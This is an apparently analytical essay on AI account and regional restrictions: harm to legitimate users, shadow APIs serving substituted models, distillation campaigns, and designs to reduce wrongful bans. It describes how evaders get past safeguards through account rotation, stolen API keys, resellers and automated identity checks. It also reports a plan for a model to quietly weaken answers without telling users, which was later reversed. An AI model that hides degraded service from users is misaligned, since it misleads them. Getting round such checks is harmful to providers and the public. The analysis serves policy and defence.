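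Refugees have the same problem and fewer ways to solve it. An Afghan refugee in Germany may have no valid identity document, or only an Afghan passport. If a company treats that passport as proof of residence, it will wrongly count her as living in Afghanistan.

Travellers can break the rule without knowing it. The policy bars a French engineer from using Claude during a week in Shanghai because the city is in an unsupported region. If her employer's VPN sends her traffic through Paris, she may never notice a problem, but she may look to Anthropic like someone in China trying to hide their location.

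Some people lose eligibility without doing anything. If a Chinese investor bought 60% of a German engineering firm, its staff would fall under the ownership rule even though their jobs had not changed. A visiting scholar in Canada whose salary comes from a Chinese university may count as an employee of a barred organisation.

People who use a VPN for safety may be the hardest to protect. For example, an exiled Belarusian journalist in Lithuania might hide her network address because she fears the Belarusian security services, and she may still have a Belarusian passport and bank card. Someone in Minsk who is evading the rule could present exactly the same signals. The journalist could prove where she lives, but only by disclosing her address, which is the information she most needs to keep private.

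Submitting evidence doesn't always get an account restored. 新智元 quotes a developer whose team had built more than ten Claude projects and who found the account disabled one Monday. The developer sent an appeal with a business licence and evidence of the team's work, and received a standard rejection. The article names supported-region checks as one cause of that autumn's bans, but doesn't establish that they caused this one.

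### How people in China get access

In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the market that many Chinese internet users rely on to reach foreign sites. An "airport" is an underground subscription service that carries a customer's traffic through a computer in China to another abroad. The researchers found 3,431 active airports by scanning websites and reading advertisements on Telegram.

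In a survey of 1,667 people who regularly get round China's internet filters, 55% used paid proxy services known as "airports". Respondents cited access to ChatGPT as one of the attractions. Those who relied only on airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. The survey ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and recruited people through online groups devoted to avoiding censorship, so respondents were probably more skilled than the average user. The survey doesn't show how many people in China use American AI models.

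The low price suggests that a determined user can get around a regional block for little money, but using an airport has other drawbacks. Customers give personal details to operators they don't know, and often pay through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which the government can monitor. Of the 15 airports that Habib and colleagues tested for censorship, 12 blocked sites about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, and nine blocked foreign news outlets.

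Xie and colleagues interviewed 15 undergraduates at a prestigious Chinese university in the summer of 2024. Two had never used ChatGPT because they had no VPN or foreign account. Two others had what they called legal access through internships or study in the US. The other students' methods included VPNs, borrowed accounts and intermediaries on social media. One student had shared an account with a boyfriend who was studying abroad, and lost access when they broke up. Another doubted that the services classmates bought were connected to the real ChatGPT.

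All 15 had used Chinese chatbots, which were easy to access and good at Chinese. Xie and colleagues found no significant overall difference in performance between the Chinese and foreign models they compared, though students complained of filtered content. Losing ChatGPT may therefore matter little to a student writing an essay or doing a coding exercise. It matters more to someone asking about a subject the Chinese government censors, or to a researcher whose experiment requires a particular American model.

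### What the unofficial sellers deliver

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to AI models. They counted a service as a shadow API only if it worked in restricted regions, sold access with its own credentials and did not disclose how it reached the model.

One study of papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 found 92 projects whose published code called a language model through an API, 21 of them through a shadow API. It then searched GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, and for any new ones that turned up, and identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of these papers. Most of the researchers worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

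The study then tested three popular services on eight models each, for a total of 24 "endpoints". It used a fingerprinting tool that sends a model chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At another three, they matched the right model but differed a lot from the official version's answers.

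Chance errors can't explain 11 failures. In a controlled test on endpoints running known models, the tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average.

However, judging by the matches, only six of the 11 are clear cases of a customer getting something worse. For example, two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model. Four others matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller has no obvious reason to do that, so these may be routing mistakes or errors by the tool. The last service matched an older version of the DeepSeek model it advertised.

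The shadow APIs also did badly on medical questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the shadow APIs, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. On one question, about a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asked to move to another hospital, the official API gave the right answer in all three attempts, while all three shadow APIs got it wrong every time. On a test of legal reasoning, the same model scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the shadow APIs.

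Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, which suggests that the sellers had not swapped it for a cheaper model and that the two headline results concern different faults. The three services' answers matched the official ones between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. Such similar rates suggest a shared cause, perhaps a common supplier or a setting that limits how long the model can reason, but Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish this from their data.

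A customer would struggle to notice any of this, and someone who tried a few ordinary questions before paying would probably be satisfied. One service that advertised GPT-4o-mini seemed to be using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score similarly on a set of hard science questions (42.93% and 44.61%), but on competition mathematics Qwen scores 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

The findings on model quality apply to three services during one period and to models from 2025. They don't show that the other 14 services cheat. One of the three did fairly well on science and mathematics, with an average drop of 2.64 points.

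### Why honest users end up there

An excluded user can only buy from an unofficial seller or go without. Cheated customers can normally complain to a named company, sue it or leave it a bad review. But Zhang and colleagues found that people with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and that only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services have since closed. Customers can hardly complain to OpenAI or Google either, because they broke those companies' rules to get access.

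The operator of such a service can also read and keep users' requests, because it must receive them in readable form to pass them on. These requests may include source code, unpublished research or medical questions. An official provider receives the same text, but it is a known company with a privacy policy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure what the operators store, so this is a risk rather than a finding.

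Researchers who use shadow APIs can pass the harm on to readers who never used one. If a paper reports how GPT-5 behaved but the service was running a different model, its readers get the wrong result. In one safety test that tried to trick Gemini into giving harmful answers, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the shadow versions scored about 0.67, so a study that used a shadow API would have made Gemini look safer than it was.

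Shadow APIs attract people who want lower prices as well as people blocked by regional limits. The services in the study also sold DeepSeek, a Chinese model that people in China can get directly. If American companies opened their services to everyone, the market would probably shrink a good deal but survive.

### Is the security worth the cost?

The security case for regional limits begins with the difficulty of detecting misuse from requests. If a defence contractor asks Claude to tidy a logistics database, the request may look exactly like one from a supermarket. Filters on requests won't stop the contractor, nor will its promise not to misuse the model if its government can overrule it. Refusing to serve the whole company is crude but doesn't depend on detecting misuse. Firms that evade the rule still lose reliable service, support and the ability to build openly on the model.

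This argument is much stronger for firms than for individuals. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100 Chinese-controlled firms and one in 100,000 individual users would put a model to serious military use. By the threshold formula, if blocking always worked, refusing a firm would be worthwhile if missing an abuser did more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block. For an individual, it would have to do more than 99,999 times as much.

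A good argument against making an exception for individuals is that firms would pose as them. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have already used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. If Anthropic accepted every student in China, a laboratory could sign up as 10,000 students, and the chance that a given "individual" was really part of a firm would no longer be tiny. The exception therefore works only if the company can tell which accounts belong to real individuals.

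Part of the case against the limits is that they are unfair to people such as a student in Tehran, who didn't choose her government and may well oppose it. She loses a source of information that her government doesn't control, which is in tension with Anthropic's stated aim of advancing democratic interests. The chatbots she can still use may be censored, and reaching the blocked ones through unofficial routes may expose her to the authorities.

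The limits may also weaken the security they are meant to provide. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) links the absence of ChatGPT from China to the growth of domestic models from firms such as Alibaba and Baidu, although the Chinese government's blocking must have contributed. Honest customers who buy from a reseller also give it income, and their ordinary traffic can hide a distiller's.

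The ownership rule seems easier to defend than excluding whole populations, which is easier to defend than banning emigrants. Most of the security argument depends on a government's power over people and companies within its reach. A Russian engineer in New Zealand is largely outside Russia's reach, although the state might still put pressure on his relatives at home. The company could also check his location, since New Zealand has a record of his visa.

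## What determined evaders do and how much the checks stop

Whether the harm to legitimate users is worth accepting depends largely on *e*, the share of blocked abusers who are really stopped. Nobody has measured *e* for an AI service, but AI companies have described many of the people they caught. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and they wouldn't include anyone who gave up at the phone check or whom Anthropic never caught.

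### Ways back in

A blocked user can open another account, buy access from a reseller, borrow or fake an identity, break into a customer's account, or switch to a different model. A man in Bangladesh who used Claude to write fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. Iranian state propaganda bodies registered with foreign phone numbers. A Russian-speaking criminal automated the identity checks on exchange and marketplace sites and tricked other people into completing real checks for him. These sites' checks resemble the ones AI companies use.

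Stolen access is especially hard to stop with account checks. A customer's software sends an API key, a kind of password, with each request, and anyone who copies the key can use the account. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks. The accounts belonged to real customers, so verifying those customers more thoroughly would not have stopped the attackers. If the AI company bans the account to stop an attack, it also cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

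### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented evaders are Chinese AI laboratories, among them three that Anthropic accused in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The reseller networks behind them, including one with more than 20,000 accounts, replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

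Anthropic said it had responded by improving detection and tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. In April it began identity checks on Claude users. Most of its September figures, in the last column below, are much higher.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
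|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have become better at recognising distillation, and the traffic might have grown even more without the new checks. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a high *e* for laboratories. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

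Traffic per account varied widely. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot, which was secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude, sent almost 300,000 exchanges over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six a day per account, which is less than many ordinary subscribers send. A usage limit could catch Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's would look normal unless Anthropic linked them. Linking accounts is also the method most likely to flag unrelated people who happen to share an address or a card.

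Bans can still make distillation more expensive. Suppose each replacement account costs $25 (an invented figure) and lasts ten days at 850 exchanges a day. The accounts then add about 0.3 cents to the cost of each exchange, which a large company would barely notice. To raise that to 10 cents, Anthropic would have to ban each account within about seven hours. That would push Anthropic to act on very new accounts, which it knows least about, and it would probably ban more innocent people as a result.

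Even a large cut in traffic might not hinder a distiller much, because a small number of good answers can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated some of them to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. At Alibaba's peak rate, one account could collect 5,000 answers in six days.

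### The US advisory and China's reply

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a company blocks one.

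The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but it isn't clear how much of it is independent, because the agencies may have relied on the companies' own data. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

Some of the agencies' recommendations could harm legitimate customers. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, but an enthusiastic new subscriber might do the same. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then unknowingly pay for worse answers and have no reason to appeal.

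A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In talks in July, according to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The defence of distillation as a technique is reasonable, but whether the firms used fake accounts to get the outputs is a separate question that matters more for judging account checks.

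The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What bans did in other cases

The table covers seven of the other operations that Anthropic shut down.

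| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What had already happened | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform giving virologists in unsupported regions access to Claude | A filter blocked a grant application | It served dozens of researchers | The operator was back within days |
| Russian propaganda at a radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | Daily broadcasts | Not stated |
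| Posts pretending to come from ordinary Kenyans | Tip from OpenAI about a returning user | Batches of 50 posts, with no sign of reaching real people | Not stated |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Investigations into the region | At least 8,913 articles, mostly with little engagement | Not stated |
| Dating apps whose AI personas posed as people | Not stated | At least 25,000 people had talked to the personas in two weeks | Not stated |
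| Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Not stated | Over a terabyte taken from one company alone | Not stated |
| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Not stated | Software designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The system kept running on local models |

In most of these cases Anthropic doesn't say whether the person came back, so we can't assume they stayed away. The bans also came at different stages. Anthropic closed one commercial surveillance project while it was still a pilot, before finding any sign of use against real targets. In Mali, the developer lost access to Claude only after Claude had helped build the software.

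Influence operations often had little effect even before their accounts were banned. In June 2026, OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, both probably from China, that were producing posts and cartoons about American technology policy. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) says that one group reached ChatGPT through VPNs. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, the company rated the impact of the data-centre campaign in the lowest of six categories. Even a ban that fully stops such a campaign prevents little harm.

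Some operators return or spread their work across several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probably Russian influence operation returned and used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for other companies' video models. The Kenyan case suggests that sharing information between companies can help. OpenAI had noticed a returning user, and its tip led Anthropic to the operation on Claude.

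### When the account tells more than the request

Anthropic often says only that its "internal investigations" found an operation, so readers usually can't tell whether the first clue came from the account or from the requests. Two biology cases are the best argument for account-level signals. One researcher was using Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, and another was redesigning toxins for a national programme. Anthropic's biology filter let most of this work through, as intended, because the same research can produce medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

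In such cases, the user's identity and institution matter, and a single request can't establish either. Anthropic concludes that it can offer its strongest biology capabilities safely only to users it has vetted. That is a good reason to check people who want those capabilities, but a much weaker reason to check everyone who uses Claude.

The same cases could also be examples of collateral harm. The venom project's stated goals included painkillers and antidepressants, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking all 35 might well be justified if one could contribute to a biological weapon, but it would mostly stop people who were doing nothing dangerous.

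### What identity and phone checks have done elsewhere

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found that abusive language fell overall after the rule took effect. The effect was clearest among people who commented only once or twice, while heavy commenters changed much less. Abusive comments are very different from fraud or hacking, but the result fits the idea that identity checks mainly deter people who aren't very committed.

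The policy also had side effects. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two Korean sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, partly because illegal posts had not clearly decreased and users had moved to foreign sites that didn't ask for identification.

Phone checks can raise an abuser's costs, though not permanently, as Google's experience shows. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) tracked the black market for phone-verified Google accounts over ten months. Prices fell by 30–40% as sellers exploited cheap internet-based numbers, until Google penalised the carriers they were abusing. AI companies presumably raise prices too by refusing such numbers, but fake verifications still often cost well under a dollar.

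Google also reported in 2019 that sending a code to a user's recovery phone stopped all automated attempts to hijack an account, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. The check was less effective against more determined attackers, though Google studied break-ins to existing accounts, not new registrations.

A check that stops 76% of attempts can stop a much smaller share of attackers, because they can try again. If each attempt independently had a 76% chance of failing, someone who tried five times would have about a three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once. A company that counts blocked attempts will therefore overestimate *e*, especially for people who can keep trying.

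No comparable study of an AI service has been published. Anthropic says it can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or use from unsupported countries, and that it bans accounts that fail. It doesn't say how many of the banned users were abusers or how many returned. A company could measure how much abuse the check prevents by randomly choosing which borderline accounts to check, then comparing later confirmed abuse in each group. It would have to include abuse from replacement accounts, or it would overstate the check's effect.

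### Evidence for investigators

Account records can help identify people even when they don't stop them. OpenAI (2025) found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address reportedly used to send phishing messages. In February 2026, Anthropic matched the technical details of requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These cases are good evidence that account data helps investigators, although both companies were judging their own attributions.

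Registration details can also mislead. The Iranian operators hid their location when they signed up, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions employed them. Anthropic identified them by combining those disclosures with letterheads in their documents and public information about the people involved. None of the identifications described here depended on a passport or a selfie. Records of that kind might still help police who have a court order, in cases that companies never publish.

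A ban can end an investigation too early. The operator of the virology platform came back to Claude after he was banned, which is the only reason Anthropic learned that he had changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models and that the chikungunya virus research had moved beyond a funding proposal. If he had switched entirely to another provider, the ban would have looked more successful.

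Companies can share what they find, which makes it harder for evaders to move between services. According to Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate against unauthorised distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But one company's mistake could make innocent users look suspicious to the others.

### Models that need no account

Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public, and its developer can't ban them. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, already rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key tests, according to DW. Someone Anthropic rejects can download such a model or rent access from a host with looser checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI models in use and treats models run on people's own machines as a gap in what those controls can cover.

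Several of the people Anthropic caught could already have used other models. A Chinese military researcher ran a model on an internal network while also using Claude to build targeting software. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI couldn't say why people in China had used ChatGPT instead of a Chinese model to criticise American AI. These choices suggest that the gated models were better or more convenient for at least some of the work, but they don't show that the users would have failed without them.

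The usual reply to the substitution argument is that a lead of several months still matters. If a closed model can find serious software flaws six months before a downloadable one can, defenders have six months to find and fix many of those flaws. The delay helps less with biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine or treatment usually takes far longer. It helps very little with fake reviews or political cartoons, which older models can already produce.

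Distillation makes the lead harder to keep. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Checks that slowed distillation could also delay the downloadable models that let people avoid the checks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thinks distilled models may not keep their abilities as detection improves. That depends on detection improving faster than evasion, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 show little sign of that so far.

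Restrictions on particular models have a better record than general account checks. The criminal who automated identity checks also attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. Fable's cyber safeguards led Zhipu to give up trying to copy the model's hacking skills and switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model.

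Zhipu's case shows that capable groups can be pushed towards less protected models, though it was a filter on what Fable would do, not an account check, that pushed Zhipu. But the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot was still able to extract a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

### What this implies for *e*

Ansari concludes that the available controls work only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates. The cases above fit this conclusion fairly well. The values in this table are rough judgements, not measurements, and apply to a general ban from one company's service.

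| Who is blocked | What the block usually does | Plausible *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acting on impulse or chasing a free trial | They lose interest or find it too much trouble | Over 50% |
| A small-time scammer or propagandist | It costs them time and accounts, but resellers are cheap | 10–50% |
| A professional criminal | It pushes them towards stolen accounts or other models | Under 10% |
| A well-funded laboratory or state-backed group | It interrupts their work, perhaps for days | Close to 0% |

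The first estimate has some indirect support from South Korea, and the last has the most direct support, from the distillation campaigns. The middle two are the least certain. All four could be higher for a restricted capability that no other available model offers, and they will fall as comparable models become available for download.

These estimates weaken the case for banning people on slight suspicion of distillation or state-backed hacking. If missing an abuser does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful ban, lowering *e* from 50% to 1% raises the probability of abuse needed to justify a ban from 0.2% to about 9%.

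The strongest remaining case for general checks is that they might stop an unskilled person who wants to do something terrible and would give up, or take much longer, without a capable model. Such a person may not have a reseller or a second identity ready, so *e* could be fairly high, and the harm prevented would be enormous. But they are also likely to ask for dangerous help openly, so a filter on requests has a good chance of catching them without any account-level signal.

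Wrongly banned people probably stay out more often than determined abusers do. A nurse who loses her account doesn't have thousands of others to switch to, and if she obeys the terms, she won't open a new one to get around the ban.

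## Designs that would reduce harm to legitimate users

A company can reduce collateral harm by flagging fewer innocent people or by taking less away from those it flags. AI companies already do some of the latter, but the best tools for reducing errors, or at least counting them, have mostly been tried outside the AI industry.

### Gating the capability instead of the account

If a company is mainly worried about a few dangerous model abilities, it can give everyone the ordinary model and check only the people who want those abilities. An applicant who fails the check keeps access to everything else, and the company has far fewer people to check. Ansari points out that identity checks for training models involve a few large customers, while requests to a finished model are small, very numerous and often generated by software.

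OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for cybersecurity. OpenAI's programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the equivalent for Claude.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue for defensive work, Red for penetration testing and writing exploits | Defense, Red Team, and Specialized for testing critical infrastructure |
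| Tier open to individuals | Blue | Defense |
| What individuals need | A paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | A paid plan, an identity check and a description of their security work |
| Newest models in that tier | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Looser safeguards on Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| After a refusal | Another attempt only if OpenAI offers one | A new application after seven days |

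Independent penetration testers do worst under these rules. Their work belongs in OpenAI's Red tier or Anthropic's Red Team tier, and neither company accepts individual applications, although OpenAI says a few individuals have access as exceptions. A one-person firm could qualify for Anthropic's tier with a recent credit for reporting a publicly catalogued software flaw. Without that or similar proof, it would be ineligible because Anthropic requires two certified testers as well as a business registration at least a year old.

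Biologists outside large institutions have had even fewer options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. In August 2026, Anthropic still kept biology and chemistry researchers on its weaker Opus models. It has since let life scientists apply for its strongest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

An honest security firm can also be denied one capability because of its location, though it keeps its account. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed an organisation's legal environment and the risk that a government could compel access among the possible reasons for refusing it.

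Access has widened quickly. About 200 organisations could use Mythos in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and individual bug hunters could apply by December. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also invites non-profits and volunteers who maintain free software to apply for subsidised use. Neither company's programme page gives the share of applicants it rejects.

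The extra checks also introduce errors. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but told them to reapply with no guarantee of getting back in. They kept their ChatGPT accounts, so the mistake harmed them much less than a ban would have.

Daybreak's security rules put the whole account at some risk. Individual members must turn on a setting that disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. Anyone who then loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. The setting protects a powerful account from thieves, but an applicant who only wanted fewer refusals may not expect this risk.

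Approved members still run into mistaken blocks. In a September email reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic offered a member a form for reporting suspected false positives and said its team would review the specific block. Most banned users get a worse remedy, since here the reviewer can look at a particular request and the member can explain it.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. A legitimate user gets a somewhat worse answer but keeps the account and can continue working.

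Anthropic chose to make the classifiers too broad at first so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Anthropic said they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average, but this isn't a false positive rate, and it doesn't show which users were affected. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions (an invented figure) and the classifiers fired in all of them, the average could still be below 5% even though biologists had requests diverted from the model they were paying for in every session.

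Safeguards also harm people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted answers to Opus, a weaker model. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch to Opus may not explain the whole gap.

The errors fell, though not steadily. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after the government's June order, it added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, with advice from outside experts, it rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology and retrained the biology classifier on the new rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks then fell by about 85% in testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said Claude Code users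 would see around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

Fallback probably makes this kind of improvement easier, because diverted users are still customers and can report the mistake, while many wrongly banned users never appeal.

Anthropic handled requests about building frontier AI models differently. Fable would still answer them, but less well, and the user wouldn't be told. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, quoted the plan in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Lambert accepted the visible safeguards as consistent, even if frustrating, but called the hidden one misleading and said he could no longer trust the model for his own research.

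Anthropic reversed the decision within days. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these fallbacks visible as well. It had defended the original plan in a post that frb shared in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes.

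That may be true, and Anthropic did warn of more false positives after the change. But outsiders can't check a claim about errors that users can't notice. A wrongly flagged researcher would also unknowingly publish results from a weakened model, much like the researchers who used shadow APIs. The visible version seems clearly better, even if it produces more false positives.

Falling back also lowers the threshold for acting. Suppose a missed abuser does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful ban, and banning stops 10% of abusers. Banning then does more good than harm when the probability of abuse is above about 1%. If a wrongful fallback does a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful ban and falling back stops as many abusers, the threshold drops to about 0.01%. The company can reasonably act on much weaker suspicion, but if it diverts 200 times as many innocent people as it would have banned,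 it does twice as much collateral harm in total.

### Warning and limiting before a ban

A company can also respond in steps. It might start with a warning that names the type of violation, as EU law requires for some suspensions. It could then cap the account's use, then suspend the account for a few days, and ban it only if the problem continues. This gives innocent users time to explain and careless users time to stop, though it doesn't make the detector more accurate.

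Many of the people Google cut off from Antigravity in February would probably have disconnected their outside tools if Google had asked. According to Sharma, Google now says its standard approach is to warn users before disabling the service they misused.

A warning also gives real abusers time to continue. Alibaba's distillation accounts each made roughly 850 exchanges a day, so a week's grace would allow almost 6,000 exchanges per account. Capping each warned account at 50 exchanges a day would reduce that week's total across Alibaba's 3,500 accounts from about 21 million exchanges to about 1.2 million. The cap would not affect Moonshot's low-volume accounts. For the most serious suspicions, such as work on a biological weapon, the company should skip the early steps.

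Companies can let banned users download their chats, so that even a correct ban doesn't destroy their past work. The download gives someone distilling the model nothing new, because they have already received every answer. The main danger is that it might go to an intruder who has hijacked the account, so the company should first confirm who is asking.

Refunding unused days after a ban is a little harder, because it would also make throwaway accounts cheaper for abusers. A customer banned two days into a 30-day, $200 subscription would get back about $187, but an abuser whose $20 account lasted ten days would also get back about $13. A company could limit this by refunding each person or card once, and only to the card that paid.

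### Shared addresses and independent signals

Providers can estimate how many people share an IP address before using it as evidence of abuse. They can then raise request limits with the number of users and give little weight to a link between two accounts that share an address through carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT). Giotsas and Fayed say Cloudflare is using its CGNAT detector to improve its own security products and is helping customers adjust their rules.

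The drawback is that abusers can hide behind the same shared addresses. A company that gives less weight to the address therefore needs other evidence, so requiring several signals helps.

In the earlier hypothetical service, 100,000 of the 100 million accounts are abusive. One signal catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate users, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are abusive. If the company bans an account only when a second, equally accurate signal also flags it, and the two signals' errors are independent, it bans 81,000 abusers and only about 2,500 legitimate users. About 97% of its bans are then correct, but it misses 9,000 more abusers than it would with one signal.

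Real signals often share a cause. A recent emigrant's card, phone number, passport and time zone can look like four pieces of evidence, but all four reflect her move. If the second signal also flags 10% of the legitimate users whom the first one flagged, the company wrongly bans about 50,000 people, and only 62% of its bans are correct. So besides counting signals, the company has to measure how often they wrongly flag the same person, and it should want at least one of them to be based on what the account has done.

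### Proving a fact without revealing an identity

A company can enforce a limit of one account per person without knowing who anyone is. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and gives the holder a separate pseudonym for each service. It rests on anonymous credentials, an idea the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the 1980s. One way to build it works like this:

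1. Maria shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that she doesn't already have a credential.
2. Her phone creates a long random secret, *s*, and sends the issuer a sealed version. The issuer signs this without learning *s*.
3. When she signs up with an AI company, the phone computes a pseudonym, *n = F(s, company name)*. The same secret and company always give the same *n*, but nobody can work backwards from *n* to *s*.
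4. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the issuer signed a secret and that *n* comes from that secret.
5. The company checks the proof with the issuer's public key. If *n* already has an account or a ban, the company refuses the new account.

Another company would get a different pseudonym, so the two couldn't match their records. The issuer wouldn't learn where Maria used the credential. She could use a similar proof to show that she is over 18 or lives in a supported country. An exiled journalist could prove her country of residence without giving anyone but the issuer her name or address.

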